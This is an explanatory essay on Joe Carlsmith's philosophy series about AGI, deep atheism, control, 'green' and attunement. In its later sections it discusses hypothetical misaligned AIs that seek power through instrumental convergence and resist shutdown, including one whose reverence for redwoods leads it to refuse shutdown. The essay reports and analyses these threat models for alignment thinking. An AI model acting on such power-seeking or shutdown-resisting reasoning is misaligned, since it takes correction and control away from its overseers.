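# Joe Carlsmith on green, attunement and loving a world one does not trust

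## Deep atheism and the pull towards control

"Otherness and control in the age of AGI" is a series of ten essays that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2024. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can do. The essays are about how agents with different values should treat one another when some of them are machines, and how much power any of them should seek. According to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he has an Oxford doctorate in philosophy and has written reports on power-seeking AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked when he wrote the series. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was moving to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to help design Claude's character and the "constitution" that describes it.

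The first seven essays in the series build a case against the wish to control everything. By Carlsmith's outline, he opens with gentleness towards animals, aliens and AIs, and with the risk of being eaten by them. He then describes the mistrust that he calls deep atheism and the hunger for control it can produce. Next he takes up the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people worried about AI treat the machines as a hostile tribe, and argues that the same worry should extend to other humans. In two further essays, he looks for restraint in tolerance and respect for boundaries, and in the ethics of shaping other minds' values. In the last three, "On green", "On attunement" and "Loving a world you don't trust", he considers what else should temper the mistrust and how much of it to keep.

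Carlsmith's target throughout is a cluster of ideas he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, could wipe out humanity. He warns readers not to confuse their opinion of Yudkowsky's philosophy with their opinion of the danger, because people with very different philosophies, such as fundamentalist Christians and solipsists, can also object to AIs killing everyone.

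### What a deep atheist mistrusts

Ordinary atheists deny that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God exists. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith calls this shallow atheism. Deep atheists also fundamentally mistrust nature and bare intelligence, meaning intelligence considered apart from whatever values it serves. Yudkowsky's version combines four ideas that are easy to confuse.

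One is naturalism, the view that nature is all there is and that no goodness lies underneath it. If a perfect God had made everything, you could infer that whatever exists is somehow for the best. Without that God, you have to judge separately whether a thing is good, and the evidence is often grim. Wasp larvae eat their way out of living caterpillars, and old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Yudkowsky adds an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles for small populations and, as Yudkowsky tells it, got beetles that ate eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the cited paper and found that those beetles had eaten fewer eggs and larvae than the control group, though he allows that the result may be in some other paper. The case against nature hardly depends on the beetles, but the episode shows that readers can accept a grim story as uncritically as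 a comforting one.

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral truths exist independently of the attitudes of agents. Anti-realists usually also hold that agents do not converge on the same values as they get smarter, and this narrower claim matters most for AI. It is close to orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith explained this mechanically. Suppose that having a value means, roughly, having something in your head that classifies states of the world and is connected to your behaviour. A builder could connect any classifier. Getting better at chess never leads a chess engine to help the meek. An agent that loves paperclips can do moral philosophy of a kind, wondering whether a particular bent piece of metal really counts as one, but it will reach conclusions quite different from ours. We expect aliens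 to agree with us about mathematics, but the anti-realist sees no such reason to expect them to agree with us about ethics.

Moral realists can resist this, but it's less clear that doing so should comfort them. Perhaps any sufficiently clever mind would learn the moral truth and be moved to act on it, in which case smart AIs would become good on their own. Carlsmith observes that few realists would bet on that and skip the training. Most would say instead that a clever AI may learn the moral truth and not care. But then they expect roughly the same behaviour from the AI as Yudkowsky does, so the practical dispute is much more about whether clever minds converge on the same values than about metaphysics.

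The remaining two ideas concern belief, and here Carlsmith has a real disagreement with Yudkowsky. An honest inquirer tries to see the world as it is, and so cannot rule out a hypothesis for being too horrible. Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, call this attitude scout mindset. It leaves you open to arbitrarily bad news, even if you believe in God. After his wife died, C. S. Lewis worried that God existed and was evil.

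Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about what the inquirer will find. He writes, "You are not safe. Ever." He thinks people start to grow as rationalists only after their core trust in the sanity of those around them breaks, as his did with his Orthodox Jewish parents. This mistrust extends to teachers, traditions and governments.

Carlsmith replies that this doesn't follow from honest inquiry. Honest inquirers can't trust in a way that ignores the evidence, but there is plenty of evidence about parents, institutions and natural processes. They could weigh it and end up 99.3% confident that everything will be fine. The mere possibility of danger doesn't justify constant vigilance either, because vigilance takes a lot of effort, a point Carlsmith takes from the writer Kaj Sotala. If your mother tells you something is safe, whether to check depends partly on whether you would do a better job than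 she did.

So Yudkowsky has to argue from the facts, and he can't dismiss everyone who disagrees as too cowardly to face the truth. Carlsmith thinks he is right about some of the facts. Death and disease are real, and animals do get eaten alive. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky most powerful in an essay on the death of his brother Yehuda at nineteen. He is less persuaded by Yudkowsky's low opinion of other people's competence, and remarks that you can make yourself an orphan by deciding that everyone else is a child.

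### From mistrust to control

Carlsmith borrows two words from Chinese cosmology, and admits to ignoring some of their traditional meaning. Yang, in his usage, is active and controlling. Yin is receptive and lets go. An honest inquirer is thoroughly yin about beliefs, since the whole point is to take in the world without pushing on it. For a deep atheist that is about the only place where yin feels safe. The reasoning, as Carlsmith reconstructs it in the Stanford lecture, goes like this:

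1. Letting go usually requires trust. If you care how something turns out and leave it alone, you are counting on whatever else decides it.
2. Nothing else deserves the trust. Nature is indifferent, and a clever mind serves whatever values it happens to have. Competition selects for power, so a competitor who will sacrifice goodness for power has an edge over one who won't.
3. Things that nobody steers come out worthless. Of all the ways to arrange the matter in a room, a few contain happy people and a few contain suffering people. Nearly all the rest are junk.
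4. Partial agreement about values is not enough. A libertarian and a utilitarian may back many of the same policies today, but give each of them the power to rearrange every atom and they would build very different universes.
5. So for the future to be good by your lights, agents with your values must steer it. And nobody has your values quite so exactly as you do.

Carlsmith discusses a far-reaching example of the pull towards control, Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". In it, Moloch, a god who devours children, stands for uncoordinated competition. Alexander knows that central control could produce a Stalin, but he concludes that the only way to protect human values is to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe.

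Carlsmith doesn't offer this as a proof. He calls the idea that most arrangements of matter are worthless a hazy intuition, and it depends on what you value. If all you want is an absence of suffering, a random heap of sand is fine. The mistrust of competition rests on open empirical questions, such as how much goodness disadvantages a competitor and how well very intelligent agents would coordinate. The conclusion also comes in degrees. An agent that is easily satisfied, or that cares only about the near future, has much less to gain from ruling the universe, and accepting power that came with no downsides, ethical or otherwise, is very different from plotting to seize it. Carlsmith counts the prediction that AIs will strongly converge on dangerous power-seeking among the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, and the possibility that it is false gives him much of his hope. He still calls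 the risk "disturbingly substantial".

The argument is uncomfortable because it works for anybody. A misaligned AI in your place would see that the universe won't make paperclips unprompted, that humans want something else and that they might switch it off. Power would help it, as it would with nearly any goal, a claim known in the field as instrumental convergence. On this picture every capable agent is grabby by default, so when we call such a machine grabby and voracious, our only remaining complaint is that the wrong agent won. Carlsmith notes that a utilitarian with enough power would face the same temptation, since ordinary human bodies are unlikely to be the best possible use of their atoms.

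If small differences in values become enormous under extreme optimisation, then even a superintelligent version of your mother might build a universe worth no more to you than one full of paperclips. Writers on AI risk often speak as if humanity were a single team. Maybe humans would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith says he hasn't yet heard an argument that they would. The usual reason for deferring to wiser people also weakens. You might hand power to Abraham Lincoln because he is wiser than you, but if both of you could increase your wisdom without limit, the main difference left would be your values, and you already prefer your own.

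### "The Sword of Good"

Yudkowsky published a short story in 2009 that dramatizes much of this. Hirou, a fantasy reader from our world, learns that he is the lost heir to a magical empire. His guide, the wizard Dolf, tells him that a Lord of Dark is about to cast the Spell of Infinite Doom, which will annihilate the Equilibrium, the balance of light and dark, luck and misfortune, and put one man's will in its place. In *On green*, Carlsmith reads this as a direct echo of Ursula Le Guin's Earthsea, where apprentice wizards learn that the world is in Equilibrium and that they must not change a grain of sand until they know what will follow.

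The Lord of Dark, who calls it the Spell of Ultimate Power, answers that there is no Equilibrium. He says wizards use the word exactly when they don't want to bother. They live in castles while others starve, and they heal their friends but not the cripple in the street. Yudkowsky sets this up early in the story, when Dolf heals a companion's scratch with a touch of his staff and the party soon afterwards rides past a legless beggar. Hirou wonders only whether the beggar might be a spy.

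It's a strong reply, but it mainly shows that the wizards are hypocrites. A wizard who went hungry with everyone else could still think some spells are too dangerous to cast.

Before the quarrel over Equilibrium, the Lord of Dark asked Hirou to kill Dolf, because the spell requires the sacrifice of a wizard. He also asked for the Sword of Good, which kills the unworthy on contact. Now the sword fills Hirou's mind with the pain of everyone in the world, and he beheads Dolf without asking anything further. The Lord of Dark touches the blade, lives, and promises not to trust himself. "I don't trust you either," Hirou whispers, but he adds that he doesn't expect there is anyone better. He then closes his eyes until the end of the world.

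Carlsmith reads the spell as a metaphor for AGI and asks whether choosing good really looks like giving ultimate power to a well-meaning man whom nobody can hold to account, with a killing on request along the way. The story gives this doubt some support, since Hirou himself says that the sword tests only intentions and doesn't guide anyone's steps. The argument for putting the right values in control has the same gap, because someone with excellent values can still make a disastrous mistake, and nobody would be in a position to stop them.

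Carlsmith is careful about how much of this he attributes to Yudkowsky, who may have wanted readers to feel this unease. In 1996 the young Yudkowsky called for reaching the Singularity, the takeoff of superhuman intelligence, as fast as possible, but he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2002. He now opposes a race to build AGI. He proposed that an aligned AI carry out the extrapolated wishes of present-day humanity, which is much more inclusive than one sorcerer's will. Carlsmith is concerned about where the philosophy leads people, whether or not Yudkowsky goes there.

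### Five colours

Dolf is a poor advocate for whatever truth there may be in talk of balance. To find a better one, Carlsmith turns to the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose five colours some people use to classify what drives individuals and institutions. He takes the scheme from the writer Duncan Sabien, who credits Mark Rosewater for much of it. Carlsmith doesn't play the game, and the glosses are his own:

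- White: morality
- Blue: knowledge
- Black: power
- Red: passion
- Green: no single word will do

He describes effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, as white, blue and black, and rationalism as mainly blue and black. Dolf's Equilibrium is green. Many people in both movements see green as one of the main mistakes, the colour of people who tell you to make peace with death. In his closing essays, Carlsmith asks whether it is anything more than a mistake.

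Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't reject deep atheism or dismiss AI risk just because deep atheism could justify a grab for total power. In the Stanford lecture he called this kind of reasoning common and said that truth doesn't work that way. He would love it if a perfectly good God lay underneath everything, but he doesn't believe that one does. A frightening conclusion is a good reason to recheck the steps that led from mistrust to control, several of which are shaky, but it isn't evidence about whether nature is kind or whether a smarter machine will share our values.

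## Green: respect and joy in what we do not control

Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* has a much better spokesman for green than Dolf. Ogion the Silent keeps goats in a forest and hardly talks. He once stopped an earthquake by calming the mountain with words, but he rarely uses his power. He lets the rain fall, though other wizards turn it away by magic. His apprentice Ged hopes to learn spells and is frustrated to learn mostly about herbs and seedpods.

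In "On green" (March 2024), Carlsmith uses Ogion to introduce the colour he couldn't sum up in a word. He associates green mainly with nature, but also with tradition, family, health and the films of Hayao Miyazaki. Its core is a kind of yin, a reluctance to remake things and a reverence for them as they are. Le Guin also argued for this outside her fiction, warning in a lecture on utopia that anyone who tries to rebuild the world risks destroying "what in fact is".

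### The case against green, and green-blindness

Carlsmith agrees with much of the case against green. People who appeal to nature's harmony have told rationalists to accept death and effective altruists to accept the suffering of wild animals. Critics would add that such people were wrong about economic growth, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. People who appeal to nature also have trouble saying how much interference is too much. If curing death interferes too much, it is unclear why curing cancer doesn't. Even Ogion has this problem, since the earthquake he stilled was as natural as the rain he let fall.

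Carlsmith also finds Le Guin's vision unambitious. Her lecture describes a society with a modest standard of living and a low, constant birth rate, which has learned to live without destroying itself or its neighbours. She says she can barely hope for that much. Carlsmith would prefer such a society to extinction, but he thinks we should aim for something far better.

Carlsmith worries, though, that people can be right about all of this and still miss something. He calls it "green-blindness" when people are so opposed to green that they can't see whatever wisdom it has, because it strikes them as incomprehensible or as a simple confusion of the natural with the good.

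Carlsmith has a particular reason to worry about green-blindness among people who think about AI. The machine Yudkowsky fears is nearly the opposite of green. It overrides every boundary and tradition and covers the planet with one thing, much as an invasive species takes over an ecosystem. Carlsmith knows the comparison is loose, because humans are an invasive species too, and an ecosystem of different kinds of machine, each maximising its own office supply, would still be a disappointment. But the fear of too much change, too fast, is a conservative fear, and it's odd for people who have it to see no use in green, the conservative colour.

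### Three translations

People who don't feel the pull of green often try to make sense of it in terms they already accept. Carlsmith goes through three of these translations:

- **Blue:** We don't know enough to interfere. Ecosystems are too complicated to steer, and a custom may serve a purpose that nobody can see any more.
- **White:** Interfering will violate moral rules, because other beings have rights and interests that we'd trample on.
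- **Black:** Some things are too strong for us, so we should save our energy. Nobody should spend their life on a perpetual motion machine.

Carlsmith thinks green includes all three concerns. It could even serve to remind the knowledgeable of their ignorance and the powerful of their limits. But if green were only about ignorance and weakness, people would need it less once they had the vast knowledge and power that Yudkowsky expects AI to bring. Carlsmith grants that they might need it somewhat less, but part of him suspects that people with that much power would need it even more. Whether that's right depends on what green includes besides concerns about ignorance, weakness and ordinary moral rules.

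If you ask green-minded people how they would treat a forest if they knew everything and could do anything, they may well refuse to answer, and may object that you are no longer asking about human beings. This frustrates philosophers, who use thought experiments to separate ideas. Carlsmith shares the frustration but wonders whether there is some wisdom in the refusal, given how deeply our minds are built for not knowing and not being in control.

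He finds the blue translation the most natural but saves it for his next essay, on attunement. In "On green" he discusses the other two.

### The redwood and the emissary

Carlsmith finds the idea of casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber repugnant, but the usual reasons don't match what he feels when he looks up at such a tree. Environmentalists sometimes say an old forest might help us find the next vaccine, but he doubts that anybody joins the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, for that reason. Other people's love of the tree is a reason to spare it, but it doesn't explain what they love. Appealing to the welfare of the animals that live there raises the question of whether wild animals' lives are good. The reason that comes closest is that the tree itself is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. But he isn't thinking of the tree as conscious,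 and talk of its rights feels strained.

Carlsmith's list leaves out a fairly obvious reason, which a commenter on the essay gives. The commenter wouldn't wantonly fell a rare big tree either, but only because they take care with any irreversible decision about something rare, as you might hesitate to drop a quest item in a video game. You can test this by supposing that we could regrow the very same redwood by tomorrow morning. If cutting it down on a whim still seems wrong, this caution can't be the only reason. But for many people the feeling would probably weaken a lot, which suggests that the commenter has explained much of it.

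Carlsmith himself has doubts about this feeling, because it responds to a tree's size, age and charisma, which seem an arbitrary basis for an ethic. He allows that it may just be a confusion, and says this is close to the parts of green he trusts least.

Carlsmith offers one argument for respecting old things. A deep atheist may say that the past has authority over you only if your own values grant it some. Carlsmith replies that your values may refer to things outside you, even though your brain does the valuing. If you care about your lineage, for example, you care about something in the world that you may not yet know much about. By destroying something old, you might then destroy part of what you value before you find out that you value it. This is a decent reason for care, though it looks a lot like the blue translation again, with ignorance of yourself added to ignorance of the world.

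His other example shows more clearly what the white translation leaves out. An emissary arrives from an alien civilisation. It is billions of years old, has fought in interstellar wars and understands reality far better than any human. You should be scared of it, and you should ask what you owe it morally. If you use the simplest model of a rational agent, a set of goals plus the power to pursue them, the only thing left to do is check how far its goals match yours.

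Carlsmith thinks this leaves out part of how to meet such a being. Real creatures have histories and peculiarities. Humans cry at funerals, and ChatGPT learned by predicting the human internet. If you start by dividing the emissary into capabilities and values and grading each, you assume you are the judge, and you show no interest in what it might think of you or how it might change your mind.

Orthogonality still applies, so the emissary may have bad values, and Carlsmith says that you can't simply trust them or defer to them. He compares our position to that of children among powerful adults, some of whom are abusive. He thinks we should be respectful and willing to learn, but firm enough to hold our ground. He would reserve the fuller kind of respect for beings that meet a moral standard, one that excludes abusers but admits those whose values differ from ours. He concedes that he can't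 say exactly what this respect consists of, and that it carries a risk of "getting-eaten-by-aliens".

### Joy in what is not you

On the black translation, letting go is a sad necessity. Carlsmith answers with an old story about God. In the beginning, God was alone and had complete control. So God made other beings and left them free, knowing that they could turn away, and they did. Carlsmith is interested in God's choice to give up control for the sake of company. Christians often tell the story to explain why a good God would permit evil, but Carlsmith doesn't endorse it as a defence, since a decent God could surely have found a better version of freedom.

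He also rejects the idea of freedom in the story. Whoever makes a creature either gives it its values or leaves them to some other process, such as a random number generator. Either way, the creature doesn't create its own values from nothing. Similarly, he argues that if we decline to shape an AI's values out of respect for its freedom, something else will shape them.

People often show the same preference for company over control. You can't love someone in the usual way if they never surprise you. Wonder and curiosity require something outside you. People enjoy surfing, dancing with a partner who leads well, and letting a piece of music carry them along. Carlsmith thinks it makes sense that we turned out this way, because our ancestors always had to respond to a world they didn't control. He adds that some things, such as cancer and the Nazis, should mainly be defeated.

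This seems right, and the black translation can't easily account for it, because a surfer who could raise or flatten every wave would have lost part of the sport. But it does less to weaken the argument for seeking power, since people who treasure what they don't control can still want enough control to protect it. The surfer doesn't want to control the sea, but might want a good deal of power over anyone who plans to build a harbour there.

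Discussions of AI risk are usually about humans having too little control, but Carlsmith also sees a danger in their having too much, even if everything goes well. He asks what love would be like if you could design the person you love, and where you would go for wildness once everything was tame. He notices that people often find futures of chrome and blue light cold, and warm to them when somebody adds plants and sunlight. Alexander wanted a Gardener over the whole universe, but Carlsmith likes the image of a garden because gardeners sow and weed and then have to let things grow.

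Carlsmith thinks a utopia could be far better than the present even if it lost some of these pleasures, so he doesn't conclude that we should keep the future modest. He hopes people would find ways to preserve the pleasures. His best guess is that much of the value lies in more radical changes, and that the wrong sort of green could lead us "catastrophically astray".

### Taking guidance from what exists

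In an appendix, Carlsmith offers another explanation of respect, though he is especially hesitant about it. He suggests that green-minded people may take guidance from "God", meaning the Real, or whatever happens to exist.

His clearest example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who taught at All Souls College in Oxford. Cohen thought that if you could tear down All Souls and put something better in its place, you'd have some reason to refuse, simply because the college is valuable and already there. Other reasons could outweigh this one, and it doesn't apply to bad things. But it goes beyond wanting the world to contain valuable things, since that alone would always favor the better replacement.

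Many people feel something like this about endangered species. When Sudan, the last male northern white rhino, died on 19 March 2018, his keepers cried. Nobody cries for the species that never evolved. People also love their own dogs this way, and wouldn't trade them for slightly better ones.

By contrast, a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would in a simple case create a new person with fifty happy years ahead rather than give an existing person another forty. Someone who also thinks that killing is no worse than letting die can end up in favour of killing people to replace them with happier ones. Cohen's view avoids this conclusion because it gives the existing person a claim that the merely possible one lacks.

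But nature is a strange guide to how to act, since some ants raid the nests of other species and carry off the young to raise as workers. Carlsmith thinks the bigger problem is that nature gives no guidance at all, because everything real is part of it, including styrofoam and chainsaws. If you say that a redwood deserves respect because it has survived so long, someone can cut it down, and then it has not survived. Whatever you do becomes part of nature, so "follow nature" never rules anything out.

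Deep atheists usually say that green-minded people make the familiar mistake of trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". Carlsmith replies that deep atheists who have any ethics do something similar. They believe nature is all there is, so their own hearts are part of it, put together by evolution and accident. When they look to their deepest values for guidance, they are trusting a piece of nature too. So they can't reject green just because it moves from facts to values.

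The reply works against a quick dismissal, but the two positions aren't quite equal, because your heart prefers some options to others while nature as a whole doesn't. A green-minded person has to choose which part of nature to listen to. Cohen does this by limiting his principle to valuable things, but he presumably has to consult his heart to decide which things are valuable.

Carlsmith accepts this view only to a limited extent and calls it one of the diciest parts of green. He thinks you should often replace a good thing with a better one, if it really is better after counting the costs of the change and people's attachment to the old thing. Cohen's principle may deserve some weight, but Cohen declined to say how much, which Carlsmith considers the important question.

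### Is green just a feeling?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth admired how well the essay described something he disliked. He reviewed it for a retrospective on the best posts of 2024 on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists his review among the most interesting and reports that Carlsmith won first place and had six posts in the top fifty.

Wentworth explains green as companionate love, the warm attachment people feel towards family and friends, which he links to oxytocin. Some people extend it to all humanity, to trees, or to the universe. He believes he is probably genetically unable to feel it, so he asks whether green would be useful to someone who doesn't already care about it. He thinks not, because human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful, and it would be bizarre if they went wrong on just this group of things.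 He argues it's more likely that babies and families weren't useful enough to appeal to people on those grounds, so evolution made people love them for their own sake, and that love then extended to trees. That would make green roughly a terminal value, something people want for itself. He doesn't object to others having this value, though he doesn't share it.

A commenter replied that Wentworth had rejected only one story about why green might be useful, and that he had made up that story himself. The commenter thought green helps people who can't think of everything and who share the world with other minds. It makes them less likely to tear down something whose purpose they haven't understood, or to cause a disaster by acting alone, and it makes them easier for others to trust. The commenter doubted that green would do much for a single agent in an otherwise mindless universe. Someone objected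 that this defends green only on blue and black grounds. The reply was that you should sometimes take the green view even when you can't see how it is useful, because it will turn out to be useful a reasonable share of the time.

In a similar exchange under Wentworth's post *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right?*, one reader compared this kind of love to alcohol at a party, where people relax partly because they know everyone else is drinking too. When two people each know that the other feels it, both can lower their guard. If that's right, the feeling is useful in a way Wentworth's argument missed, because its value depends on what other people believe about you.

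Wentworth's appeal to oxytocin is the weakest part of his case. Another reader reported feeling plenty of companionate love, and at about four had made their mother throw a few frozen peas out of the window so that they might grow, yet had the same reaction to the essay as Wentworth: "Screw Green." Carlsmith could accept most of Wentworth's review. He never says that everyone needs green to reach their other goals, and his remarks on love and dancing are about things people enjoy for their own sake. Even if these pleasures began as an evolutionary shortcut, that doesn't count against them unless it also counts against loving your children. But Wentworth does show that someone who has looked at the redwood and felt nothing will find little reason in the essay to change.

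### Can a machine be green?

You might want an AI to have some green even if you feel none yourself. Carlsmith suggests that several lines of safety research are attempts to formalise this wish. Researchers on soft optimisation want an AI that stops at a good result instead of pushing for the most extreme one. Those who work on low impact want it to do its job without changing much else. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the AI. In each case, researchers hope that a powerful AI will leave us unharmed even if it doesn't share our values exactly.

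Designing an AI to have low impact raises a problem similar to that of taking guidance from nature. To measure how much an AI has changed the world, you need to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, and somebody has to choose that baseline. If the AI cures a patient who would have died, the designers have to decide whether the patient's survival is a side effect to minimise. Telling the AI to "leave things as they are" isn't enough, because the designers still have to say which parts of the existing world deserve protection.

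Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is "anti-natural" for an agent that is good at getting things done, because instrumental convergence gives such an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he points out that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. You could reward an AI for being switched off, but if the reward is too large, it will try to get itself switched off. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a coherent formula that avoided both problems and didn't find one. He compares the task to getting a system that has learned arithmetic to say, as a special exception, that 222 plus 222 is 555.

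Carlsmith concedes that green may be too incoherent to build. But he thinks Yudkowsky overrates what one group's failure shows about how hard the problem is, and he suggests that the philosophy may be at fault. If you model every agent as goals plus power, a wish to leave some things alone will look like a malfunction. Humans are at least modest evidence that it isn't one, since they get a great deal done and most of them would still rather dance with a partner than control one. However, humans are not superintelligent, and most would not choose to be switched off.

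It's hard to settle this by observing current AIs. Yudkowsky expects many of the arguments against accepting shutdown to occur only to highly intelligent AIs, so good behaviour from a weaker model doesn't refute him. A weaker model that resisted shutdown wouldn't prove him right either, since its developers might have trained it badly. A developer's published principle that its models must accept shutdown shows what the developer is aiming for, but not whether it has succeeded.

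The various parts of green could also conflict in an AI. An AI with a deep reverence for redwoods might refuse to shut down while loggers were in the forest, whereas a perfectly corrigible one would help the loggers if the people in charge told it to.

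## Attunement: receptivity as a way of learning what matters

In *On attunement* (2024), Carlsmith returns to the blue translation of green and agrees that humility about our own ignorance is a large part of green. But people like Ogion also seem to have a kind of knowledge that has more to do with what matters than with what would help you win a bet.

### The gap about goals

Rationalists usually use "rationality" to mean forming accurate beliefs and achieving your goals. By this definition, even freezing at parties or falling off your bike is a failure of rationality, because you didn't get something you wanted. Carlsmith thinks the definition still leaves out terminal goals, the things you want for their own sake. A moral anti-realist can criticise a goal that rests on a false belief, for example by telling someone who treasures a relic that it's a fake. But if the person already knows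 all the facts, the anti-realist can say almost nothing about whether the goal is worth having.

On the usual anti-realist account, goals come from desire (red), and reason is, as David Hume put it, the slave of the passions. You want something, so you want the power to get it, and so you want knowledge, because it helps you gain power. On this account, knowledge is two steps away from what rationalists care about, even though they look like lovers of knowledge. Carlsmith adds that many of them may love knowledge for itself, but the philosophy doesn't require them to.

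An anti-realist can explain why selfish agents would make and keep deals, but deals protect only those who have something to offer. On this view, an agent that doesn't happen to care about the weak has no reason to spare them. The rest of morality is one more thing an agent might value, "another brand of paperclips", as Carlsmith puts it. That will disappoint anyone who wants to tell a committed maximiser of suffering that it is wrong, and not merely that they want different things and are ready to fight about it.

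*Realism and Rationality* raises a related difficulty. Rationalists are very interested in moral uncertainty, which philosophers usually understand as uncertainty about what you ought to do. If there are no facts about what you ought to do, it's hard to see what rationalists are uncertain about. They could answer that they're unsure what they would care about if they saw clearly. But then they need an account of what seeing clearly involves, and attunement offers one.

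### Zadie Smith and Joni Mitchell

Carlsmith defines attunement, roughly, as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". Your attention shifts from yourself to something else, which strikes you as important, though you may have looked at it many times before. In a passage he quotes from Marilynne Robinson's novel *Housekeeping*, a woman digs up new potatoes on a windy evening and walks back to the house wondering what she has seen.

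Another of his examples comes from *Some Notes on Attunement* (Smith, 2012), in which the novelist Zadie Smith describes how she came to love the singer Joni Mitchell. When friends played Mitchell at college, Smith heard only wailing. In her early thirties, on the way to a wedding in Wales, she begged her husband to switch Mitchell off in the car. They stopped at the ruins of Tintern Abbey, where she stood at the east window looking at the hills and then noticed that she was humming a strange piece of music. Mitchell's songs now make her cry so uncontrollably that she can't listen to them in company.

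Smith distinguishes this from acquiring a taste. She learned to admire Dostoevsky by forcing herself to reread *Crime and Punishment*. With Mitchell, she hadn't found out what an open-tuned guitar was or made herself listen again. She wonders whether it helped that she knew so little about music and that her critical mind was busy with the view.

The songs had not changed, and she had learned nothing new about them. Carlsmith says attunement often feels more like realising something than like changing a belief. It also differs from strong desire. Hunger, lust, pride and fear are often more intense than attunement, and much more common, so if your true heart were whatever you felt most strongly, it would usually be one of these. But people seldom look back on a moment of hunger and try to live up to it.

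Familiarity may explain what happened to Smith. She had been hearing Mitchell on and off for years, often through people she loved, and may have come to like the music before she noticed. The stakes were also low, since disliking the album *Blue* wrongs nobody. Carlsmith wants experiences of this kind to guide ethics, where mistakes can harm people.

### Should we trust it?

Carlsmith doesn't set out his case as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

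1. Some experiences seem to show us that something beyond ourselves matters.
2. Many of us trust these experiences more than others when we decide how to live.
3. Nobody has a settled theory of why they deserve that trust.
4. We have to make decisions, some of them enormous, before anybody has one.
5. So we should keep listening to these experiences in the meantime.

Carlsmith feels pulled towards moral realism by the sense that something is being shown to him, because it feels like receiving knowledge about value. But this is weak evidence for realism. A commenter on the essay sketched how a brain could produce the feeling without any moral facts. In this account, experience keeps changing what we value, much as AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself the board game Go, came to value patterns that nobody had written into its code. After such a change, the same board would look different. If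 realists and anti-realists should both expect people to have these experiences, having one is little evidence for either view.

Carlsmith has other reasons for leaving moral realism open. In an earlier essay in the series, he says the strongest objection to it is that we seem to have no way of finding out the moral facts. But similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness, and he thinks a good answer to those puzzles might make the objection less damning.

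Trusting attunement is harder to defend, because you can't tell the good cases from the bad by the feeling alone. The same commenter pointed out that if you blunder into a wasps' nest, wasps' nests will stand out with new meaning from then on, but nobody would call that attunement. We use the word only for changes we approve of. Heroin and brainwashing also change what people care about, and someone at a cult initiation might well report a quieter self, an open heart and a feeling of coming home.

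Carlsmith accepts that knowledge can revise what we take from such moments. He says that attunement without knowledge isn't real attunement, which is a little too convenient, because it would let him deny that any experience that turned out badly was attunement. Still, the claim suggests checking whether a conviction lasts, and whether it survives learning more about its object and about how you came to have it. A convert who learns that the leader planned the music and the fasting has a reason for doubt that Smith doesn't have, since her husband only wanted to see a ruin.

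Carlsmith expects attunement to turn out to be a mixture of knowledge and desire. When he calls some kinds of caring his true heart, he may mean only that he trusts them more than others and that they leave a deeper mark on his motives. He thinks that would still be a very important fact about him. *The Life-Goals Framework*, by another anti-realist, offers a tidier account. It defines a life goal as something you want for its own sake and have adopted an "optimizing mindset" towards, which includes caring about preventing changes to the goal. That mindset would help keep the cult from changing your goals, but it might also keep Tintern Abbey from changing them.

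We have to act before we have the theory, as people always have. Carlsmith compares the invention of AGI to a bridge that we have to cross half blind, and from which we might all fall at once. Having to act without a theory is a reason not to discard a way of noticing value just because we can't yet explain it, but it doesn't make every deep conviction a good guide.

The argument is much weaker for people who don't have these experiences. Carlsmith doesn't think that attunement shapes everyone's core values, and a reader like Wentworth, who felt no pull towards green, need not accept even the first step. At most, such readers could treat other people's reports as testimony. Smith's college friends pitied her, and she now agrees that she was missing something, but she agrees because she has come to love the songs. Somebody who had lost a faith could equally say that they used to see something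 that wasn't there.

### Lewis and the conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis worries about a future in which people have lost touch with value altogether. Lewis was a moral realist who used the Chinese word Tao for an objective morality that he thought cultures everywhere had recognised. He imagines a generation of "conditioners" who no longer believe in the Tao and have the power to decide what all later generations will value. In Lewis's example, a Roman father who believes that it is sweet to die for one's country passes on to his son what he was taught, as old birds teach young birds to fly. A father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, treats the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chicks. Lewis concludes that shaping other people's values without the Tao is tyranny.

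Carlsmith rejects most of this. A world without objective morality may be frightening, but that isn't evidence that we don't live in one, and Lewis gives no advice in case we do. His argument also implies that anti-realist parents are wrong to teach a small child to share, because the child has no settled values to consult.

Choosing someone's values does not always enslave them. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who loves only paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. You have chosen what Bob will care about, but he can think and decide as freely as someone whose values came about by chance. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house and rewriting her brain would be very different.

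Lewis also assumes that people who see trees and minds as parts of nature must treat them as raw material. Carlsmith's counterexample is Yudkowsky, a thorough naturalist who writes with great feeling about beauty. Lewis asks how the conditioners could consult their sense of duty when deciding whether to keep it. Carlsmith answers that you can ask whether to stop loving joy, and refuse because you love joy. This answer works for people who still love joy, though it wouldn't lead anyone who had stopped to love it again.

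Carlsmith keeps Lewis's fear that people who can't see a kind of value will fail to protect it. He also keeps Lewis's image of human reason within the Tao as alive and "growing like a tree", branching out as circumstances change. If the Tao means something more like "life lived from attunement", Carlsmith can agree that we should stay within it.

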